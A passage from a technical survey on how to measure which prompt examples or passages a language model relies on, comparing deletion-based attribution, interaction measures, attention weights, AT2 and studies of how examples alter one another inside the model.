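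So for 41–56% of the originally correct answers, the model still answered correctly when the listed location was masked, but not when all the copies were masked. Masking random lines of the same area changed far fewer answers (4–10%). The samples were small (25 to 32 correct answers per model), and every input contained a copy by design. In a separate sample from the same benchmark, about one question in five had an exact restatement of a needed fact outside the listed location.

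ContextCite divided the credit among the copies in these documents, much as the averaged scores do in the capitals case. The listed passage got about a third of the score that a comparable passage without copies received, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. The scores of all the copies together added up to about the score of the passage without copies. A reader who looks only at the top of such a list could miss the information the answer depended on.

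Yuan and colleagues also point out that masking can't show which copy the model read. If the model took the number from the chart, masking the chart leaves the paragraph, so the result looks the same as if the model had read the paragraph. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can identify where a claim came from, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model tested. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from another source or from memory.

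*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) reports better results for leave-one-out. In sets of documents with many interchangeable copies, the documents whose deletion had the largest effect covered 79% of the answer set, the facts that the documents were designed to supply. Random rankings covered about 65%, so leave-one-out closed about two fifths of the gap between random rankings and full coverage. This measure counts any copy, so a method can do well without giving every copy a fair score. Real copies are rarely perfect substitutes, and small differences between them may be enough for a useful ranking.

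### RISE and repeated context

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE that is meant to stop repetition from inflating importance. It divides the prompt into units, such as instructions and passages, and asks how much each unit tells about the output once the rest is known:

$$\text{RISE}_i = \frac{I(C_i;\,T \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;\,T \mid C_{\setminus j}) + \varepsilon}$$

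*T* is the model's output, *C* with the subscript *i* is a unit, and *C* without *i* is everything else. *I* is the conditional mutual information, which is zero when the unit adds nothing to what the rest provides. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero.

Exact duplicates therefore both score zero, as Sengupta and colleagues prove. Leave-one-out gives the same result for the capitals. Zero scores for both conflict with their own illustration, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the first should get the credit. They also state that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, but that can't be true of an exact copy, because the unit it copies then drops to zero.

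The researchers tested the score on GPT-2, using questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They duplicated instructions, paraphrased and reordered text, and added near-copies of passages, keeping only cases where the model's answer stayed the same. They counted any change in the scores as instability. But a copy can make a passage unnecessary without changing the answer, and a score that measures the effect of removing that passage should then change.

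On 20 questions, the scores from removing units gave the most stable ranking across versions of the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for attention scores and 0.31 for RISE. On a measure of how much credit is split among duplicates, where lower is better, attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and removal 0.73. Sengupta and colleagues expected RISE's low rank stability because it deliberately moves credit away from copies. However, their breakdown by type of change gives RISE correlations of 0.69–0.74 and split scores of 0.06–0.10, which are hard to reconcile with the averages.

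Another test used 30 prompts with overlapping passages. Removing the units that attention ranked highest damaged the answer less, on average, than removing those it ranked lowest. RISE did much better, but in this test it seems to have offered nothing beyond leave-one-out, whose results it matched to every reported digit on both measures.

Sengupta and colleagues list in-context examples among the possible units but tested only instructions and passages. The same basic problem applies to examples, because two identical examples can replace each other just as two identical passages can. But redundancy is harder to detect in examples. "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" share no words and are redundant only because they show the same task. Unlike repeating a passage, repeating an example also repeats a label, which can shift the prediction. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that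 a set of examples is useful because of its overall composition as well as the quality of each example, which is a reason to expect examples to interact in ordinary prompts.

### Compensation inside the model

Redundancy also exists among a model's internal components. Researchers often study a component by ablation, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average or its output on another prompt. If later components make up for the loss, the effect looks small.

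McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time while it completed factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely word also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

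Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation for single attention heads too, across several model families and on ordinary text (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The compensation varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from a routine step that rescales the model's internal vector. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

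*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines three attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete a sentence with the right one of two names. In the intact model, the correct name leads the other by 2.57 logits. Removing all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

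It may be misleading to call such heads backups that switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them work against the main signal all the time, and that weakening the signal also weakens this opposition. They asked four models whether statements were true and changed the strength of the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. A component's contribution *E* to the verdict followed a straight line:

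$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *λ* is the strength of the signal. It goes from 1 in the normal run through 0 to −1, where the signal matches the opposite verdict. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative *γ* means the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A sudden switch would have produced a bend instead of a straight line. The proportion of negative slopes may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights were linked to words for true and false.

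These experiments removed parts of the model, not examples from the prompt. When someone deletes an example and reruns the model, the change in the output already includes any compensation. That is the correct measure if reliance means how the output would change without the example. But compensation is a problem for claims about how the model used the example. If a researcher stops a few heads from attending to example 3 and the answer barely changes, those heads may still have carried information from it in the original run, and other heads may have replaced them once they were blocked.

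### Removing groups and measuring pairs

A fairly quick check is to measure each example's effect alone as well as its leave-one-out effect. For 20 examples, this takes 42 runs instead of 21. In the capitals case, each example adds 0.4 alone, and removing it has no effect. In the doubling case, each example adds nothing alone, but removing it loses 0.4. However, a prompt with only one example is unusual. *Learning What Matters* (2026) found that when most of a chain of evidence is hidden, a model often just copies the only value left. A model that sees a single review labelled "positive" might do the same, and its answer would then be weak evidence of how it used that review among the others.

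Another check follows the method of Gong and colleagues, who remove a main group of components and then measure which remaining ones have become more important. This ranked the eight known compensating heads much better than any score taken from the intact model (0.941 against 0.665 for the best of those, where 0.5 is chance). They also prove that such intact-model scores can be identical for a perfect backup and a useless component. Similarly, leave-one-out effects are zero both for "Japan: Tokyo" next to "France: Paris" and for an example that does nothing. Deleting "France: Paris" raises the effect of "Japan: Tokyo" from 0 to 0.4. With 20 examples, each such deletion requires 19 further runs. The researcher still has to guess which example to delete first, and the leave-one-out effects may not help with that choice.

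Removing a whole group of interchangeable examples is more direct, if someone can identify the group. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for passages that stated the same fact, then masked them together. This closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every copy that the language model Claude had annotated. Masking every block that contained the key number or phrase removed the answer at least as well, but it covered three times the area and changed more answers that should have stayed the same.

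A natural group of worked examples might be all those that share a label or all those that resemble the query. Deleting every example with one label also changes the balance of labels. Deleting a group chosen by similarity can change the balance too, so a researcher can compare the result with that of deleting random groups of the same size and mix of labels.

To measure a pair, a researcher can compare its joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies the inputs to robot-control models, uses a formula equivalent to

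$$I_{AB} = \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[V(S \cup \{A,B\}) - V(S \cup \{A\}) - V(S \cup \{B\}) + V(S)\bigr]$$

where *V* is the measured result and the average runs over different sets *S* of the other inputs. With no other examples, the capitals give 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, and the doubling examples give 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4. The sign separates the two cases that the averaged scores could not.

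A negative interaction doesn't always mean that the examples are redundant, though. If A alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, B alone does nothing, and adding B to A brings the probability back down to 0.5, the interaction is also −0.4. The value also depends on whether it is measured in probability or in logits. Starting from 0.5, two examples that each triple the odds have an interaction of −0.1 in probability and zero in logits. Reporting the four probabilities along with the interaction is safer.

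Measuring every pair within the full prompt takes 211 runs for 20 examples: one with all of them, 20 with one missing and 190 with two missing. A table of 1,000 rows has 499,500 pairs. Testing pairs can also miss the effect of larger groups. If a third capital is added to the first two, any one of them is enough, so deleting one or two of them shows no effect.

*SPEX* (2025) searches for larger interactions without testing every combination. In a context of 128 sentences, it found a group of three that people had marked as belonging together. With 100 inputs, it still needs about 20,000 model runs to look for interactions among up to five of them. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It masks random subsets of the input, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's output, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because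 large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs.

Their experiments used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* runs for *n* inputs, or roughly 170 to 690 runs for 20 examples. The inputs were words, sentences and image patches, so worked examples might need more runs. When each run is slow, even simple scores take a long time to compute. In the robot study by Li and colleagues, the linear scores for seven tasks took 66.9 GPU-hours. That study used 60 random sets per task, too few to estimate interactions for the 190 pairs among 20 demonstrations unless nearly all the interactions are zero.

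Whatever the method, a set of examples can be a more accurate answer than a list of weights. *Learning What Matters* gives a simple rule for choosing the set. If any piece of context is enough by itself to preserve the model's answer, the set contains every such piece. Otherwise, it contains every piece whose removal changes the answer. The rule returns A and B for both the capital and the doubling examples, so the report also has to include which condition they met. Two equal weights of 0.2 are consistent with both "either the French or the Japanese example was enough" and "the model needed both number pairs", which are different claims about reliance.

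## Reading attention weights in language models

All the scores in the last two sections require running the model again, sometimes thousands of times. Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. A weight of 0.8 on a token means only that one attention head took 80% of its mixture from that token when it gathered information for one position. Concluding that the model relies on an example takes several more steps, and each of them can fail.

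### From a weight to a contribution

A head adds up value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The model then multiplies the sum by a matrix of fixed parameters, *W*, and adds the result to the vector it keeps for the current position. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and then adding, so each token's share can be separated out:

$$W\sum_i a_i v_i = \sum_i a_i\,(W v_i)$$

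Suppose the position is the last one in the film prompt, where the model is about to write a label. Let *u* be the vector that the model uses after its last layer to calculate the logit of "positive". If later layers passed the head's output on unchanged, the head would add this much to the logit:

$$\sum_i a_i c_i, \qquad c_i = u \cdot W v_i$$

The number *c* measures how strongly a token's transformed value pushes the model toward "positive". It doesn't depend on the attention weight, and it can be negative.

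Suppose a head attends to only two tokens. The token in example A has a weight of 0.8 and a push of 0.1, and the token in example B has a weight of 0.2 and a push of 2.0.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Push toward "positive" | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Contribution (weight × push) | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Change in the head's total if the example is deleted | +1.52 | −0.38 |

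Example B has a quarter of A's attention weight but contributes five times as much, so a heatmap of the weights would rank them in the wrong order.

The last row shows that even the contributions differ from the effects of deletion. The head's total is 0.48. Deleting B makes the softmax give A all the weight, so the total falls to 0.10. Deleting A gives B all the weight, so the total rises to 2.0. A's own contribution was slightly positive, but its main effect was to take weight away from B. In a real head, other tokens would absorb much of the freed weight, so the change would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that deleting one example doesn't change the other's vectors.

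### Many heads, many tokens

Heads within one model attend to very different parts of a text. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model's answer mentioned all three of the kicker's goals, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all the heads mixes these patterns, and the weights don't show which head the answer depended on.

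The heads also differ in how much they matter for learning from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* disabled heads in 12 language models and found that this ability comes mainly from function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task as a whole.

Much of the attention goes to tokens outside the examples. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, averaged the attention maps of GPT-J over many film-review prompts. Most of the weight fell on the last few tokens of the query, especially in the first three layers, and a lot also fell on the first few tokens of the prompt. They note that language models generally attend to the start of a text. Their prompts open with the first example, so that example gets extra weight whatever it contains.

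The examples' share was even smaller in Llama 3 8B. In *The Structural Attention Tax*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured attention in the last layer as the model began its answer to some multiple-choice questions. Three worked examples together received 8.4% of the attention, the question 32.8% and the instruction 0.8%. More than half went elsewhere, probably much of it to the marker at the start of the text. Comparing the weights on individual examples therefore means comparing parts of that 8.4%.

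The length of an example matters too. Suppose one example has 60 tokens with an average weight of 0.1% and another has 20 tokens with an average weight of 0.2%. The longer example has more total weight, 6% compared with 4%, even though its average is lower. Neither measure is wrong, but a report that "the model attended most to example 3" may depend on which one the analyst picked.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

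Researchers argued about these problems before in-context learning became common. In 2019 the usual model for classifying text was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. It produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gave each word a weight, and the model made its prediction from the weighted average of the hidden states. Papers often printed the weights as a heatmap and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the prediction.

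Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The tasks were classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

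They ranked the words of each text by leave-one-out effect and by attention weight, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. If there are no ties, the rankings agreed on about 53% to 72% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Attention also agreed weakly with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in a word's representation. Gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention on nearly all the datasets.

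Irrelevant words can lower τ because their order is mostly noise. But Jain and Wallace point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects. In a simpler model they tried, which processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects was about 0.375 higher on average. They attribute this to the BiLSTM's hidden state for one word, which can contain information from every other word, so a weight on the position of "waste" isn't necessarily a weight on the word itself. Transformers also mix information between positions, in every layer.

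In their other tests, they changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states fixed. In the simpler test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the median change in the predicted probability was only 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, including some where a single word had most of the weight.

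In the other version, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The weights they found were often almost as different from the originals as they could be. In the film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the substitute weights emphasized "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

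The clearest exception was a test of whether hospital records mention diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, probably because a few specific words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swaps. The model learned its attention layer together with the rest of its parameters, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the connection that made them interesting. They also argued that a heatmap is one explanation, and finding another doesn't make it false. Jain and Wallace's search also had a great deal of freedom, because the film reviews average 179 tokens, the prediction is a single number, and they searched separately for each review.

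In the made-up head above, the pushes are 0.1 and 2.0, and only the weights 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of 0.48. If a third token had a push of 0.48, putting all the weight on it would give the same total. With 179 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights can produce that total.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of model:

- They forced all weights to be equal. On two news datasets the model did almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect), so they dropped those datasets, since attention can hardly explain a prediction that doesn't need it. On the diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
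- They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for short film reviews. For records without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.
- They gave the trained model's weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On the longer film reviews this network scored 0.905, compared with 0.863 when all words counted equally and 0.888 when it learned its own weights.
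- They trained whole new models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words.

On all four remaining datasets, these imitators matched the original model's accuracy with clearly different attention weights, although the weights differed less than those from the separate searches. When the simpler network used an imitator's weights, its score on the longer film reviews dropped to 0.700. An imitator's weights did as well as the original's only on the anaemia records. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about the words, but they advise caution to anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction.

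However, an imitator has different parameters from the original model and may rely on different words, so both sets of weights could be faithful to their own models. The test with the simpler network has a similar limit. It shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but this particular model may not have relied on all of them.

The freedom to change attention may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train imitators for question answering and sentence inference as well, but the attempt did not produce different attention.

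If reliance means the effect of removing something, the comparison with leave-one-out effects matters most, and both sides accepted it. Shuffling weights over fixed hidden states is a different kind of intervention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith, which found that attention weights help predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predict it better. All this work concerned words in a single text and models with one attention layer. A heatmap can mislead in more ways when a language model has thousands of heads, but some individual heads may have informative weights.

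### One head's attention as a vote

The best case for reading attention in a prompt with worked examples comes from Han and colleagues, whose work appeared in a journal two years later under a new title (Han et al. (2025), *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*). They propose that a language model answers the query roughly by kernel regression, an old statistical method. The prediction is a weighted average of the examples' labels, and an example's weight *w* is its share of the total similarity to the query:

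$$w_i = \frac{K(x, x_i)}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

Here *x* is the query, *x* with a subscript is an example's input, and the kernel *K* measures how similar two inputs are. Attention has the same form. If the value vectors encode the labels and the exponentials of the dot products serve as the kernel, a head's output is an average of the labels, weighted by similarity.

Han and colleagues also prove that an ideal predictor would come close to this formula as the number of examples grows. Their proof assumes that the training text comes from a hidden Markov model and that the prompt clearly marks where each example ends. Some error remains even with unlimited examples, and it is larger when the task differs more from the training text. The proof makes it plausible that a model would learn such a method, but experiments are needed to show whether a real model uses it.

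Their experiments used GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads (28 layers of 16). In the averaged attention map, the weight that did fall on the examples was concentrated on their labels, as the theory predicts. For each head, they took the largest attention weight within each example and counted it as a vote for that example's label. In the film prompt, if one head's largest weights on the four reviews were 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, "positive" would win by 0.30 to 0.10. They checked how often the winning label matched the model's answer.

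On film reviews, the vote from the best head, in layer 17, matched 89.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two labels. The vote was also correct 86.4% of the time. Most heads did much worse, and the good ones were in the middle of the model, between about layer 16 and layer 21. The head with the best average over six tasks scored between 62% and 82% depending on the task, so anyone reading the examples' weights from one head would first have to find the right head for each task.

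They also looked at what the informative heads attend to. They gave GPT-J each text alone and counted two texts as similar if its next-word predictions for them were alike. The heads whose votes matched the model's answers tended to give more weight to examples that were similar to the query in this sense, although the correlations weren't high. A simple linear model could usually recover an example's label from the value vectors near that label, which supports the idea that the vectors contain the information a vote would need.

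Choosing the best of 448 heads after seeing the results makes that head look better than it is. Han and colleagues also give GPT-J's own accuracy on the film reviews as 89.6% in one place and 80.5% in another. More importantly, they didn't disable the heads to see whether the answers changed. A head could attend to positive examples because earlier layers had already classified the query as positive, in which case its vote would match the answer without having caused it.

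A matching vote is also weak evidence about which individual examples the model relied on. Suppose one head gives the four film reviews weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Both votes are 0.7 for "positive", but the first head gives the most weight to example 1 and the second to example 3. The test checks only the total weight behind each label, and a claim such as "the model relied on example 3" is about how that total is divided among the examples.

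Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves two known facts unexplained. The order of the examples can change a language model's answer, although a weighted average is the same in any order. Min and colleagues also found that random labels did little harm, although they should ruin the answer if it were simply an average of the labels. Han and colleagues suggest that language models also draw on other cues in the text. The recent TabPFN versions do end by taking a weighted average of the example labels, so the evidence for them is more direct.

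### Attention that follows format

Zhang and Zhang studied how attention changes when a prompt contains facts as well as worked examples. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B three fixed examples and a question, and in some conditions added facts from a database of everyday knowledge. Each fact was a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as "dog, is a, pet". Some prompts had triples related to the question, others had unrelated triples, and others had neutral sentences of the same length.

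When Mistral answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, related triples received 10.3% of the attention in its last layer, unrelated triples 7.7% and neutral sentences about 3%. The examples' share fell from 22.8% without triples to 13.3% with related ones and 14.0% with unrelated ones. Zhang and Zhang call this a structural attention tax. They argue that the triples' repetitive format attracts attention regardless of their content, which leaves less for the examples because the weights always add up to 1.

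The paper's measurements suggest that content matters too. In the first layer, related and unrelated triples received nearly equal attention (7.6% and 8.0% in Mistral). In layer 20, related triples received almost twice as much as unrelated ones in Mistral (6.9% against 3.6%) and almost three times as much in Llama (7.5% against 2.6%). The claim that format attracts attention regardless of content therefore holds well for early processing but only partly for later layers. The format of the related triples is also somewhat uncertain, because an appendix describes them as "rendered as natural language". In a further test, rewriting the triples as ordinary sentences lowered their share of attention in Llama by 17–29%.

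The most useful comparison for judging whether attention shows reliance is between questions that the triples helped and questions that they harmed. On CommonsenseQA, the examples' share of Mistral's attention fell from 22.8% to 13.3% on questions where its answer went from right to wrong, and from 23.5% to 13.4% where it went from wrong to right. The attention weights changed in almost the same way even though the effects on the answer were opposite. However, the groups were small, with 18 answers getting worse and 14 getting better in the main set of 200 questions.

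With related triples in the prompt, Mistral answered 68.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly with one example and 68.0% with seven. This is another reason for caution, because the extra examples made almost no difference to accuracy even though the examples regularly drew a noticeable share of the attention. Zhang and Zhang didn't test a prompt with triples and no examples, so the model may still have needed one example.

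They describe their attention results as correlational because they didn't block attention to the triples to see what changed. They also tested only two models, both compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and one kind of formatted text. They suggest that code or data formats such as JSON might have the same effect. If so, an example containing a table could get more attention than its neighbours because of its layout. This is untested, but one could easily check it by writing the same example in two formats and comparing the attention each version gets with the effect of deleting it.

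Sengupta and colleagues found that attention weights poorly matched the effects of removing parts of the input, though they ran only a small test on GPT-2 with deliberately repetitive text. In Cohen-Wang's earlier work on ContextCite, attention averaged over all heads came close to the scores from repeated deletions for some models but was very inaccurate for others. An analyst can't tell from the weights alone whether they are accurate for a given model.

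### Learning how much each head counts

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* offers a repair called AT2. Instead of averaging all heads equally, it gives each head a coefficient and learns the coefficients from experiments in which parts of the text are missing. The score of a piece of text *s* is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where *A* is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to all the tokens of *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and *θ* is the head's coefficient.

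Suppose one head gives passages 1 and 2 weights of 0.1 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.1. The plain averages are 0.40 and 0.35, so passage 1 ranks first. If the experiments show that the first head is informative and the second mostly isn't, their coefficients might be 1.0 and 0.1. The weighted sums are then 0.17 and 0.61, which puts passage 2 clearly ahead.

To learn the coefficients for a model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 prompts with the model's answers. For each prompt, they randomly mask the context 32 times, giving every token a 50% chance of being masked in all heads and layers, and record the probability of the original answer each time. They predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that are still visible, and adjust the coefficients so that these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities on the logit scale. This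 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the program has to recalculate the attention weights.

AT2 was tested with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and on questions about documents. Another test looked at how a small reasoning model's final answers depended on the steps it had written before them. One measure was how much the probability of the answer fell after the five highest-scoring pieces were removed. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random pieces.

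AT2 beat gradients and plain averages of attention on both measures. It did about as well as linear surrogates like ContextCite's, which need at least 32 new runs for each prompt. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly, so that model's attention contained usable information that averaging had lost. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

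AT2 also helped improve a model's answers. Each HotpotQA question needs two of the several passages provided, and the others mostly distract the model. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by a surrogate model fitted to 32 deletions.

None of these tests used labelled examples, and there are reasons to expect AT2 to be less reliable on them. AT2 multiplies all of a head's weights by the same coefficient, so it can't correct the value problem within a head. In the made-up case at the start of this section, any positive coefficient still gives example A four times the score of example B, although B contributes five times as much. Other heads may or may not make up for the error. The coefficients are also fixed, so a head that matters only for an unusual task may get too small a coefficient on that task.

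The scores also have the limits of the linear surrogates they imitate, which can't distinguish the capitals case from the doubling case. Because the training rewards only correlation, multiplying all of a prompt's scores by ten would make them no better or worse. They can rank the examples within a prompt, but a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that removing the example would change the logit by 0.4.

The 64,000 masked runs justify reading these scores as reliance. With equal coefficients, the same attention weights gave poor results for Phi-3.5-mini, and only the experiments showed which heads to trust. The justification therefore covers the model that was tested, the kind of prompt in the training set, and masking as the intervention. Someone has to repeat the experiments for a new model and, for a new kind of prompt, should at least check the scores against some new removals.

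AT2 may not be worth the effort for short prompts. With the four film reviews, 64,000 runs would be enough to calculate the leave-one-out effects directly for 12,800 queries, or for about 3,000 if the prompt had 20 examples. AT2 could save a company that classifies a million reviews with one model a great deal of computation, but someone with a single disputed answer would do better to delete the examples one at a time.

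## How examples alter one another before the answer is formed

When the text enters the model, the vectors stored at the tokens of example 5 describe only that example. But in every layer each token can draw on the tokens before it, so halfway through the model these vectors may also contain information from examples 1 to 4. This flow of information from earlier examples into later ones is called contextualization. Anyone who reads attention weights as scores for examples assumes that the vectors at example 5 still describe only example 5.

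Suppose a prompt has two examples, and at the last position, where the model is about to answer, a head gives the first example a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.8. Suppose also that 30% of the second example's vector came from the first example in an earlier layer. If the layers only mixed vectors, the first example would supply 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 of the total and the second 0.56. Real layers do more than mix, so this sum can't correct the weights. The first example's attention weight at the last position covers only its direct contribution, while deleting the example removes both its direct and indirect contributions.

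### Two stages in Gemma-2

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced this flow in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used five simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with up to 10 examples per prompt. They cut the link from one position to another by replacing the key and value vectors that the second position read from the first. The replacement vectors came from a prompt of random words, and all other links stayed intact.

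They began with the fewest links that might be enough: from each input to its own answer, from each answer to the last position, and from the query to the last position. With only these links, the model can process every example separately and then gather the results, but it can't pass anything from one example to another. Then they restored some of the links between examples. With 10 examples, the accuracies were:

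| Task | Full model | No links between examples | Some links restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | not needed |

Each percentage comes from 100 queries, so a gap of one or two points means little. The losses on the top two tasks are far too large to be noise, and restoring links between examples recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the larger Gemma-2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, cutting the links still reduced accuracy on capitalization to 16% and 34%, but lowered accuracy on capitals by only 12 and 9 points. How much the examples depend on one another therefore varies with both the task and the model.

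Contextualization happens mostly in the lower half of the model, and the last position gathers information from the examples mainly in the middle and upper layers. The attention weights at the last position in those later layers therefore apply to representations that already combine information from different examples.

Bakalova and colleagues also tested what kind of information travels along these links. They swapped in vectors from another prompt for the same task, with different countries and capitals, and accuracy held up. The last position therefore seems to collect the task from an example like "France: Paris", not the specific words. The links between examples mostly carry the type of input or output, such as cities, and sometimes the task itself.

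They also checked whether the last position gives more weight to examples that resemble the query. If it does, replacing its query vector, or the examples' key vectors, with vectors from other prompts for the same task should disrupt the gathering. These replacements changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points on any of the five tasks. This doesn't fit the kernel-regression account of Han and colleagues, in which similar examples get more weight. But their evidence comes from text classification in a different model, where similarity to the query may well matter more than it does for capitals.

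### When most examples are ambiguous

Some English verbs have the same present and past form, so "put: put" could be an example of the past tense or of plain copying. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous. The full model still got 95% right. Without links between examples, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the wrong answers were copies of the query. Restoring a larger set of links, including some through the punctuation, brought accuracy back to about 90%.

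The researchers then changed only what the last position read from particular examples. For the seven ambiguous examples, they substituted vectors from a prompt in which every example was ambiguous. Accuracy stayed at 90%, so the model didn't need any information that these vectors had carried from unambiguous examples such as "make: made". For the three unambiguous examples, they substituted vectors from a prompt in which every example was unambiguous. Surprisingly, this lowered accuracy to 46%.

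So an unambiguous example carries different information when it appears among ambiguous ones, and the model needs that difference to answer correctly. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the altered examples override the misleading ones. If "put: put" comes before "make: made" in such a prompt, some of the weight on "make: made" falls on a vector that "put: put" helped to shape, so deleting "put: put" would change that vector too.

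### Splitting a function vector into examples

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, studies how much each example contributes to the model's representation of the task. It does this through the function vector, an internal vector that encodes the task the model infers from the examples.

To find the heads that produce the function vector, they shuffle the labels in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over correctly labeled prompts and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. In Gemma-2 2B, they select 20 of the 208 heads. A prompt's function vector is the sum of these heads' outputs at the last position.

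The researchers test a function vector by adding it to the model's internal vector on a prompt that contains only a query. If a country-to-capital vector is good, the model should answer "Lima" when given only "Peru". They try several layers and strengths and use the best accuracy as their measure of the vector's quality.

They isolate the part that belongs to example *i* by masking attention so that the last position can attend only to that example and the query. The function vector that results is called *v* with the subscript *i*. They then look for weights *w* that rebuild the full function vector from these parts:

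$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The rebuilt vector closely matched the actual one. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, and the average *R*², the share of variation that the fit explains, was at least 0.875, both with and without links between examples. Adding the rebuilt vector to prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the actual vector gave. A preliminary test with 20 examples gave looser fits, with *R*² between 0.69 and 0.90.

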